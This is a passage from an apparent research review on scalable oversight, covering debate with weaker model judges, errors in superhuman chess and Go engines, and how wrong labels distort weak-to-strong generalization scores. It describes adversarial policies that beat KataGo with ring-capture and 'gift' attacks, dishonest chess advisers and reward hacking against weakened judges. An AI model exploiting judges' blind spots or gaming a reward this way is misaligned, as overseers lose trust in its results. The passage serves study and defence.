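The researchers first looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a position. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line it had rejected, and looked for the simplest vector v that satisfied

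v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. "Simplest" meant having the smallest sum of absolute values, which makes most of the entries zero. Such a vector captures something that is more present when AlphaZero follows its plan than when it doesn't.

To find which of these vectors were useful for teaching, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then chose the final version's move more often in new positions. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. The researchers also removed 27 percent of the rest because their vectors could be reconstructed about as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

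Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts. They tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
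| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. By concept, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

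It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They also note that studying AlphaZero's lines may just have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. No group took the second test without seeing the lines, so practice or easier puzzles could also explain some of the gain.

AlphaZero's move also counted as the right answer, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. A grandmaster who learned to imitate AlphaZero's choices would have scored higher even without playing any better. The researchers could check this by having a different engine, such as Stockfish, score the moves chosen before and after.

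The puzzles themselves may be useful for testing supervision. Some of the world's best players failed to find AlphaZero's move in 39 of 52 attempts, so these puzzles are much closer to the limit of human ability than ordinary Lichess puzzles. An experimenter would first need to confirm that AlphaZero's move was clearly better than the alternatives.

There does not seem to be a comparable teaching experiment in Go, so the nearest evidence comes from records of human games. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of Go players' moves was fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning came out in early 2017, and then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to such engines and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*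 cites evidence that human openings also became more inventive between 2018 and 2021. This evidence suggests that people learn from superhuman engines, but it does not show whether they understood new ideas or memorized good moves.

### Debates judged by a model

Experiments with human judges are slow, which is partly why Deception Chess stopped at two games. Researchers can run hundreds of debates if they use a weaker model as the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. They used test cases to check the programs and required puzzle answers to match a hidden grid exactly.

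One copy of a strong model, the proposer, answered the question and defended its answer. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then ruled the answer right or wrong. For comparison, the judge also ruled after hearing only the proposer, a setup known as *consultancy*.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for "right" verdicts and one for "wrong" verdicts:

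F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that were justified, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge caught. A judge that accepts every answer gets a low score, even if most of the answers are right.

The table shows the gain from adding a critic. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict, based on a review of the transcripts:

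| Debater and judge | Task | Gain (points) | Checked, consultancy (percent) | Checked, debate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

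The small differences in the last two rows are consistent with no effect. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge did better without a critic under that prompt than under the original one.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic recognized wrong answers about as well as the judge did alone, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell which difference mattered, or whether both reflect weaker models.

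*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' summary, gives an example of each outcome. In one problem, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The proposer's program rejected s only if it was smaller than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so with n = 3 the program would accept s = 3 even though the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program. In another problem, the critic correctly said that the program failed when n was 0. The judge claimed to have checked this but relied on a line of code that did not exist.

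Debate may be harder in chess than in the tree example, where the judge could confirm the critic's objection with a little arithmetic. In Willis's second position, an objection to the liar's move would have been a sequence of moves ending in another position, and the reader would still have had to judge who was winning there.

The critics were also free to say what they believed, while the dishonest chess advisers had to argue for bad moves. The study therefore shows that a critic can help a judge catch honest mistakes, but it provides little evidence about deliberate deception.

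The judge did as well when it saw only the critic's opening statement as when it saw the full debate with later replies, and it reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time in the pairs that benefited. Replies may be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model using a judge's verdicts as the reward. When the judge was deliberately weakened, a model that could reply to its critic became nearly as accurate on new problems as a model trained with the normal judge and no reply. The weakened judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training, at about the same rate as the normal judge's.

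## Errors found in superhuman game engines

In the chess tests with human judges, an engine's evaluation decided which advice was good. People cannot check most of these evaluations directly, but researchers have found mistakes in even the strongest engines by comparing them with exact solutions, looking for evaluations that contradict each other, training opponents to exploit weaknesses, and testing them on problems people composed to be difficult.

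### Chess engines against tablebases

With a tablebase, researchers can count every move that makes the result worse as a mistake. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on millions of positions with three or four pieces, including the kings. They ran its network alone, and then with a search of 400 simulations per move. These are the results for four pieces:

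| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, Leela's network alone made a mistake in about 1 position in 430, and search reduced this to about 1 in 29,000. In three-piece positions, Leela made no mistakes when it searched. The search used 400 simulations, far fewer than in match play.

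With a small search, Leela sometimes picked a worse move than its network did alone. In one endgame, the network ranked a winning pawn move slightly above the alternatives, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws. The network had overestimated the position after the king move, and the search corrected this only when it looked far enough ahead to find the win, settling on the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations. In another endgame, the network's own first choice was wrong, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct it.

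Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines on endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 percent of winning positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, while Leela made them in 1.32 and 1.07 percent. Some of the mistakes would surprise a human player. When White had a queen and a rook against a pawn, 87 percent of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where White was attacking the pawn.

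These rates overstate how often a full-strength engine's labels would be wrong. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, well below their best. A 400-position search greatly reduced the mistakes in the four sets of positions where they tried it, and Stockfish can search that many positions in a tiny fraction of a second. For endgames this small, an experimenter would take the labels from the tablebase anyway. The results are more useful as a hint about engine errors in larger positions, where nobody can count them.

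### KataGo against an exact solver

No program can solve Go on a full-sized board, but some endgames are simple enough to solve. Late in a game, only a few separate areas remain in dispute. An exact solver can analyze each area as its own small game and then combine the results to find the best move.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to grade KataGo. They started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White wins by half a point with perfect play, so a mistake worth a single point loses the game. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a winning move, alone and with a search of 100 *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined:

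| Positions | Number | Network alone (percent) | With search (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems from the book | 22 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| The same problems with the areas clearly separated | 22 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Later positions from perfect play | 126 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

The problems from the book usually have only one or two winning moves, while many of the easier positions have between four and ten.

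Husna and Müller then increased the search in steps to 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with more search. In another, it never found the only winning move, and after 25,600 visits it spent almost all its search on a losing one. In some of these positions, its estimates barely differed between winning and losing moves, so they gave the extra search little guidance.

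KataGo, using 500 visits per move, also played the solver from the 126 later positions and kept the win in 90.8 percent of the games. Even a small error rate adds up over several moves, so a player who gets each move right 98.3 percent of the time has only a 90 percent chance of getting six in a row right.

### Superhuman play is not perfect play

A program can be the best in the world at a game and still choose many wrong moves. Husna and Müller cite the board game awari, which researchers solved in 2002. The solution showed that the two top programs had played a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time, although people had assumed they were almost perfect.

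Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, examined this gap in two games that a program can solve. One was Connect Four. The other was Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with every square below and to the right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. Kong and colleagues trained small programs by AlphaZero's method and compared their moves with a solver's:

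| Game | Training | Match in full games (percent) | Match in random positions (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| Connect Four | Self-play and solver's moves | 84.9 | 76.8 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play only | 60.9 | 50.0 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play and solver's moves | 94.8 | 100 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play only | 47.4 | 40.0 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play and solver's moves | 100 | 82.9 |

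None of the programs trained only by self-play played a full game without a mismatch. In Connect Four, the first mismatch usually came on the first or second move. Some of these moves may have been harmless, because the solver scores a quick win above a slow one. The random tests were also small, with 34 to 56 graded positions each.

Self-play can reinforce mistakes because AlphaZero's method trains the value estimate on the results of games. In 14 percent of the Connect Four positions where the solver showed the player to move was losing, that player won because the opponent also made a mistake. Training on those games would teach the network to rate losing positions as good.

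Kong and colleagues did not test their programs against people, and the programs are tiny compared with Leela or KataGo. Their study therefore shows how self-play can leave gaps, but not how large the gaps are in a leading engine.

On the 10×11 Chomp board, the program trained with the solver's moves played 60 full games perfectly but was wrong in 6 of 35 random positions. To describe this difference, *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) calls a program a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering the game toward positions it knows, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in any position that can arise.

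Nim illustrates the difference. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose there is one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the larger heap, and a program can become a champion here by memorizing that move. The players then have to take the remaining 100 counters one at a time, so the first player takes the last one.

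To be an expert at Nim, a program would also need to know what to do with one heap of two counters and 57 heaps of one. It should take one counter from the heap of two, because 57 is odd. Adding or removing a single-counter heap changes the answer, so the program has to work out *parity*, whether the number of these heaps is odd or even. Parity is often hard for neural networks to learn, because seeing all but one of the heaps gives no clue to the answer. Zhou and Riis's AlphaZero-style program could handle only fewer than ten heaps, although the rule for winning is simple enough to work out by hand.

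A network's weakness at parity matters less in chess, where search usually makes up for it. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 percent, but its search found the winning move after examining only a few positions.

### Evaluations that contradict each other

Even where no tablebase applies, equivalent positions should get the same evaluation. Fluri and colleagues used this to find inconsistencies in Leela's evaluations. They took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games and generated 200,000 positions without pawns. Rotating or reflecting a board doesn't change the result if there are no pawns or castling.

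Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have agreed differed by more than a given amount:

| Comparison | More than 0.1 (percent) | More than 0.5 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns, rotated or reflected | 6.1 | 0.09 |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 2.6 | 0.03 |
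| Before and after the only legal move | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| The two players' positions swapped | 0.07 | Less than 0.01 |

The rate for boards without pawns is higher partly because the researchers applied seven transformations to each board and counted the largest difference. But there were also serious errors on positions from real games. In one, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at zero because White could force checkmate.

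When two evaluations of equivalent positions differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. The test doesn't show which one. It also misses any error that affects both evaluations equally, so the rates in the table are a lower limit on how often Leela is wrong.

When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela eight times as much search, failures on the recommended-move test fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also used a program to look for failures by repeatedly altering and combining the boards on which Leela contradicted itself most. This found up to nine times as many large contradictions as testing random boards did.

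Stockfish's evaluations were also contradictory. Swapping the players' positions changed its evaluation by more than 0.1 in 15.3 percent of cases. This rate is not directly comparable with Leela's 0.07 percent, because Stockfish treats a large advantage as a certain win much sooner. Stockfish also searched only about 81,000 positions each time, roughly 1/500 of the number Lichess uses to build its puzzles.

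Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, tested whether searching deeper removes Stockfish's contradictions. They repeated an earlier study that had searched to depth 10 on a mixture of real games, random positions and checkmate problems. About 10 percent of those positions failed even the loosest version of the player-swapping test, which allowed differences of up to a pawn. With positions from real games only, the figure was about 1 percent. At depth 20, on 21,000 positions from Lichess, differences of more than 0.3 pawns almost disappeared.

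But a deeper search did not always make the scores more consistent. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 gave the same player an advantage of 0.66 pawns on the original board and 2.17 on the swapped one. The two scores had agreed at depth 19 and did so again at most greater depths. For each of 200 sampled real positions, Martin and colleagues found a depth beyond which the contradictions stopped.

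They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Transforming the board changes that order, and the order affects which moves Stockfish examines closely, searches less deeply or drops. They consider this a normal feature of the search, not a bug, but it means that a label from a single search can depend on the board's orientation.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

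Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo without becoming good at Go. The program trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with an early, weak version and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

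The program, known as an *adversary*, won 97 percent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Amateurs could beat the adversary easily.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the adversary's main attack begins with a small group that it lets KataGo surround with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the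 whole ring.

People can also learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

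This weakness went unnoticed for about three years after KataGo came out in 2019, even though many professionals and amateurs used the engine to practice and to analyze games. Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the flaw before they did, although a person can carry out the attack unaided. The huge number of games KataGo played against itself hadn't removed the flaw either.

Comparing KataGo with another engine might not have revealed the problem, because two engines with the same weakness could give the same wrong evaluation. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that similar attacks work against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. Rotating the board would probably not have helped either, because a ring keeps its shape when rotated.

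### Later defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The new versions soon beat the original adversary almost every time. But more training restored much of the adversary's success, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to attack later versions of KataGo and defenses of their own:

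| KataGo version or defense | Visits per move | Adversary's wins (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27 |
| May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, last adversary | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense, new adversary | 512 | 81 |

All these attacks used rings of varying shapes. To a person, the variations are minor and equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defenses against one shape often failed against another. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. A rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

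Tseng and colleagues defended KataGo over nine rounds, alternately training it to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat it again. The final version of KataGo reliably beat the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions learned to beat it with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. The affected programs all used convolutional networks, which process small patches of the board and combine the results. The researchers trained a professional-level program with a transformer instead, and it had the same weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that punishes the mistake.

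The defenses made attacks harder. The retrained adversaries usually won less often than the original, and most attacks worked less well when KataGo searched for longer. But the May 2024 version, released well over a year after developers learned of the flaw, still lost more than half its games to the new adversary at a superhuman setting.

### Composed problems

People have also designed hard chess problems, some of which engines fail to solve. In 1987, the grandmaster James Plaskett showed one to players at a tournament in Brussels. Several of the world's best failed to solve it, but Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, found the answer during a walk in the park. With a small correction to the original position, White can force checkmate in 15 moves.

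Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, ran Leela and Stockfish on the corrected version. After examining 60 million positions, Leela had not found the checkmate. It recommended a different move and scored the position as nearly five pawns worse for White. Stockfish 14 found the solution at a reported depth of 37, after 24 minutes on an ordinary processor, while also scoring four other moves.

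The solution is hard for engines because White is already behind in material and has to give up more. White's third move, a bishop check, lets Black capture a knight, and the benefit appears only when the search reaches the checkmate. Stockfish probably examined this move late and to a reduced depth because it leaves White with less material than the alternatives.

Leela's network directed 92.5 percent of its search to a different first move and only 7.4 percent, or about 4.4 million positions, to the right one. When the researchers played the right first move for it, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

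Leela can also miss a checkmate in a real game. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a quiet rook move. Leela's network ranked a check higher, and the search had not found the checkmate after examining more than a million positions. A conventional engine like Stockfish would normally find it almost instantly. Both examples involve versions of Leela from several years ago, and a current version might solve them.

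### How typical these errors are

Engines seem to make most of their serious errors in positions they rarely met in training. Haque and colleagues grouped winning endgame positions by the number of half-moves to checkmate. They grouped drawn positions by the number of half-moves to checkmate after the losing move that delays it longest. Leela's network, without search, generally made more errors in groups with fewer positions. Circular groups of stones in Go are a more extreme case, since strong players seldom build them and KataGo probably had little reason to create them when playing itself.

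Some errors occur in much more ordinary positions. The Go endgames that KataGo got wrong often contained long corridors where several moves were worth almost the same, and KataGo tended to choose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. In most games this mistake would lose a point without changing the winner. It is serious only when the game is within a point, as it always is in the problems from the book.

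The evidence that errors are rare in ordinary positions is also indirect. Nobody has an exact answer for a typical middlegame, and the consistency tests cannot detect an evaluation that is wrong in the same way in both positions being compared. The positions most useful for testing supervision beyond human level are those that strong players fail to solve. These are unlikely to be typical, so an engine's error rate on them could be much higher than on ordinary positions from master games.

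## What wrong labels do to a measured result

Wrong labels lower the scores of all the models in an experiment, but they do not always change how the models compare. They change the comparison mostly when some models share the oracle's mistakes more than others do.

### Errors unrelated to the models

Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and a model is no more or less likely to know the answer to a mislabeled question than to any other. A model with true accuracy p then scores in two ways. It can give the right answer where the label is right, or it can give a wrong answer that happens to match a wrong label. If c is the chance of such a match when the model is wrong on a mislabeled question, then

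measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)ec

On yes-or-no questions c is 1, because there is only one wrong answer. In chess c is usually lower, but it is higher when the model tends to choose the same wrong move as the engine.

The formula is linear in p, with slope 1 − e − ec. If e and c are the same for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, every gap between them shrinks by the same factor. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is a ratio of two gaps, so it does not change. For example, suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model are right 40, 55 and 70 percent of the time, with e = 0.1 and c = 0. Their measured accuracies are 36, 49.5 and 63 percent, and PGR is 13.5 / 27 = 0.5, the same as with perfect labels.

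Because the smaller gaps are harder to tell from noise, an experimenter needs roughly 1 / (1 − e − ec)² times as many questions, which is 23 percent more in this illustration and 56 percent more for yes-or-no questions with the same error rate. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, found that surprisingly few noisily labeled test items can be worth one perfectly labeled item at realistic error rates.

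Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) also proved, in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, that under two conditions no model's expected measured accuracy can exceed 1 − e, and a model that approaches this limit also approaches perfect true accuracy. The right label must be more common than any single wrong one, and the chance of a wrong label must depend only on the right answer, not on the question. Engines break the second condition because their mistakes cluster in certain kinds of position.

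Rankings can stay much the same even when some labels are wrong. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko describe scoring 14 world champions by how much worse their moves were, on average, than the engine's choice. They first used Crafty, an engine weaker than many of the champions. A much stronger engine, Rybka 3, later gave a similar ranking, with Capablanca first and Steinitz last at almost every search depth. But the scores differed considerably between engines, and players with similar scores could change places. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov, and Rybka 3 reversed them. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* is more skeptical, noting that an engine might favor players whose games helped to train it and arguing that a weak engine's ability to rank stronger players needs justification.

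Even if wrong labels left the ranking unchanged, they could still change PGR, because PGR also depends on the distances between the scores. If the student scores between the supervisor and the ceiling, PGR can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### When the ceiling model learns the mistakes

The ceiling model trains on the oracle's labels, so it can learn the oracle's mistakes. Suppose it copies half of them. It then gives the oracle's wrong answer on 5 percent of the questions and gets 70 percent of the rest right, so its true accuracy is 66.5 percent. But its measured accuracy is 68 percent, because 63 percentage points come from correctly labeled questions and 5 from copied mistakes.

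| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (percent) | 40 | 55 | 66.5 | 0.57 |
| Measured accuracy (percent) | 36 | 49.5 | 68 | 0.42 |

The test makes weak supervision look worse than it was. In the usual setup, the supervisor also trains on some of the oracle's labels. If all three models copied half of the oracle's mistakes, the true and measured performance gap recovered (PGR) would both be 0.5 again, so the distortion comes from differences in how much the models copy.

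Such differences are likely when the models differ in size. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found mistakes in 6 percent of the labels in the ImageNet validation set, a standard test for image classifiers. Correcting them did not change the ranking of the models. But larger models reproduced the systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, and this effect grew with the share of wrong labels in the test.

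More training data helps only if the mistakes vary. In an example from Chen and colleagues, there are eight possible questions, and each training label has a one in four chance of being wrong. A model that perfectly fits eight labels reproduces their errors and is right 75 percent of the time. With 32 labels, the right answers outnumber the wrong ones on each question, and the model is always right. If an engine misjudges every position of a certain kind in the same way, more data only reinforces the mistake because there are no correct labels to outnumber the wrong ones.

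Training choices also affect how closely a network fits wrong labels. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) compared how well networks fit the labels they received with how well they fit the truth, across 90 combinations of dataset, network design and error rate. The difference grew with the error rate but disappeared under strong regularization, which discourages a network from fitting every label. A student and a ceiling model that are regularized differently may therefore copy the oracle to different degrees.

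When most labels are wrong, a model's agreement with them can rise while its accuracy falls. *TrustNet* (2020) tested networks on correct labels and on labels with the same kind of errors as their training data. As the share of wrong labels grew, accuracy on the correct labels fell almost steadily, while agreement with the noisy labels fell and then rose. The low points in agreement came at 60 and 80 percent wrong labels, far more than a strong engine should produce.

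Experimenters can reduce the problem by training the ceiling model on one engine's labels and scoring all the models with another's. Copying the first engine's mistakes then raises the ceiling model's score only where the second engine makes the same mistakes.

### Errors on the hardest questions

So far, the oracle's mistakes have been spread evenly over the questions. Suppose instead that the questions lie on one scale of difficulty, each model solves everything up to its own level, and the oracle is wrong on the hardest 10 percent. Models that solve 40, 55 and 70 percent of the questions fail all of the hardest 10 percent, so their measured scores are correct as long as they don't give the same wrong answers as the oracle.

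The errors start to matter once a model gets that far. If the weak supervisor, student and ceiling model have true accuracies of 40, 80 and 96 percent, the ceiling model's measured accuracy is only 90 percent, and the measured PGR is 0.80 instead of 0.71. A student with a true accuracy of 92 percent would also be measured at 90 percent, giving a PGR of 1. In both cases, the errors make weak supervision look better than it was.

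In this illustration, 10 percent of all the labels are wrong, but half of the labels on the hardest fifth of the questions are wrong. An experimenter who keeps only positions that strong players cannot solve might be left mostly with questions from that fifth.

### A student that is better than the oracle

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, a student that always answers correctly scores only 1 − e, so a higher score is a reason for suspicion. For example, if an audit finds that 10 percent of the labels are wrong and a student scores 94 percent, the student must have matched wrong labels on at least 4 percent of the questions.

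Trained models can be more accurate in practice than the source of their labels. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from users or outside reviewers contain more errors than the best spam filters make, even when the filters learned from labels of the same kind.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show how misleading such a source can be as an answer key. They studied students that predict a number, such as a winning chance, and measured error as the average squared difference. They proved that

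student's true error ≤ label source's true error − student's disagreement with the source

Suppose an engine's true error is 0.10 and a student trained on its evaluations disagrees with it by 0.04. The student's true error is then at most 0.06, so it is better than the engine by at least 0.04. A test that uses the engine as its answer key would still report an error of 0.04 for the student and 0 for the engine.

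The proof assumes that the student can represent the true answer, that it finds the best possible fit to the labels, and that any weighted average of two functions it could learn is also one it could learn. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for limited data and students that can only approximate the true answer. Neither version covers best-move labels, which are not numbers.

For any kind of label, an experimenter can compare the student with the oracle by checking only the questions where they disagree. Suppose a student and a chess engine disagree on 80 of 1,000 positions, and a much longer analysis supports the student's answer on 45, the engine's on 25 and neither on 10. The student is then 2 percentage points more accurate than the engine, even though it scored only 92 percent against the engine's labels. This comparison doesn't show how accurate either of them is,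 because it leaves out the mistakes they share. It also requires a better judge than the original oracle.

### Incomplete labels and wrong labels

An *incomplete label* gives a right answer but omits others that are equally good, while a wrong label gives an incorrect answer. Both can lower a good student's score, but only a wrong label results in credit for a bad answer.

Suppose a fifth of the positions have two equally good moves, the label lists only one of them, and a model that knows the answer picks the listed move half the time. Models with true accuracies of 40, 55 and 70 percent again score 36, 49.5 and 63 percent, and PGR stays at 0.5. If the ceiling model has learned which of the two moves the dataset tends to list, it scores 70 percent and PGR falls to 0.40. Learning this pattern does not make the ceiling model less accurate, whereas copying mistakes would.

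Many of the disputed chess labels in *Trust Functions* are probably incomplete. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter kept the weak supervisor's moves that seemed most likely to be right. Of the 50,000 moves used to train each student, 4.73 percent, or about 2,400, differed from the dataset's answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used Stockfish to compare each pair of differing moves and report that 66.1 percent of the supervisor's moves led to a winning checkmate.

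It is not entirely clear what the 66.1 percent is a share of. The paper describes it as a share of the moves the filter kept, but it appears in an analysis of only the moves the dataset marks as wrong. If it is a share of the moves marked wrong, then about 3.1 percent of all the filtered moves were marked wrong but led to checkmate. Counting those as correct would raise the accuracy of the filtered labels from 95.3 to 98.4 percent. If it is a share of every move the filter kept, it is little evidence about the moves marked wrong. By Lichess's count, about a third of its puzzles involve checkmate, and a filter that favors easy puzzles could well have kept a higher share of them.

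The first reading is plausible because Lichess's file lists only one checkmate even when several could end a puzzle. A programmer building a version of the puzzles for blind players raised this problem in the Lichess forum discussion *Blind mode tutorial*, and had been leaving out all checkmate puzzles to avoid it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues counted a move as correct only if it matched the listed one, both in training the filter and in testing the students.

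Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move above the dataset's, which several equally good checkmates would not explain. Some of the dataset's labels for those positions may be wrong. But a search that is too short can also rank two moves in the wrong order, so a higher score does not prove that the dataset is mistaken.

Replacing the disputed moves with the dataset's answers lowered the largest Qwen3 student's test score by half a percentage point and the scores of three smaller ones by 0.6, 0.1 and 1.8 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the disputed moves were good training labels. The drop is somewhat surprising because the test used the dataset's answers, which should have favored students trained on those answers.

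Most of it could be noise, though. The lowest score above zero in the experiments is 0.0069 percent, which would be one puzzle solved out of about 14,500. If the test was that size, the difference between two students has a standard error of around half a percentage point, and only the 1.8-point drop is clearly larger than that. Training the same student twice could also give different results.

### Recovery above 100 percent

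A PGR above 1 means that training on weak labels worked better than training on supposedly correct ones. This is possible, but the cause is often a narrow gap, a poor ceiling model or a faulty answer key, so these are worth checking before crediting the training method.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) shows the effect of a narrow gap. In one set of math experiments, the supervisor scored 11.4 percent and the ceiling model 19.6, so each percentage point of student accuracy changed recovery by about 12 points. The best student scored 21.8 percent, a recovery of 127 percent. All the scores are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with a test of 500 problems. If so, the student solved 11 more problems than the ceiling model, a difference within the sampling error. This student's score was also the best from 20 settings, and the best of many noisy results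 tends to be an overestimate.

*Trust Functions* reports recoveries of up to 110 percent in chess, using the untrained student's score as the baseline. The largest Qwen3 student recovered 113 percent when the baseline is the supervisor's score, as it is in PGR. This falls to 101 percent with the fairer ceiling, which is the score of a student trained on the dataset's answers to the same puzzles.

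The ceiling also depends on what the test covers. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained models to predict which answers people prefer. With one method, ANCHOR, weakly supervised models beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 percentage points on the kind of data they had trained on. On new kinds of data, they were 5.45 points behind models trained on correct labels for that data. Models trained on correct labels from the original data were also 5.22 points behind, so most of the shortfall came from the change of data, not the weak labels.

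### Auditing the labels

Experimenters can check labels in several ways, and each can miss some errors:

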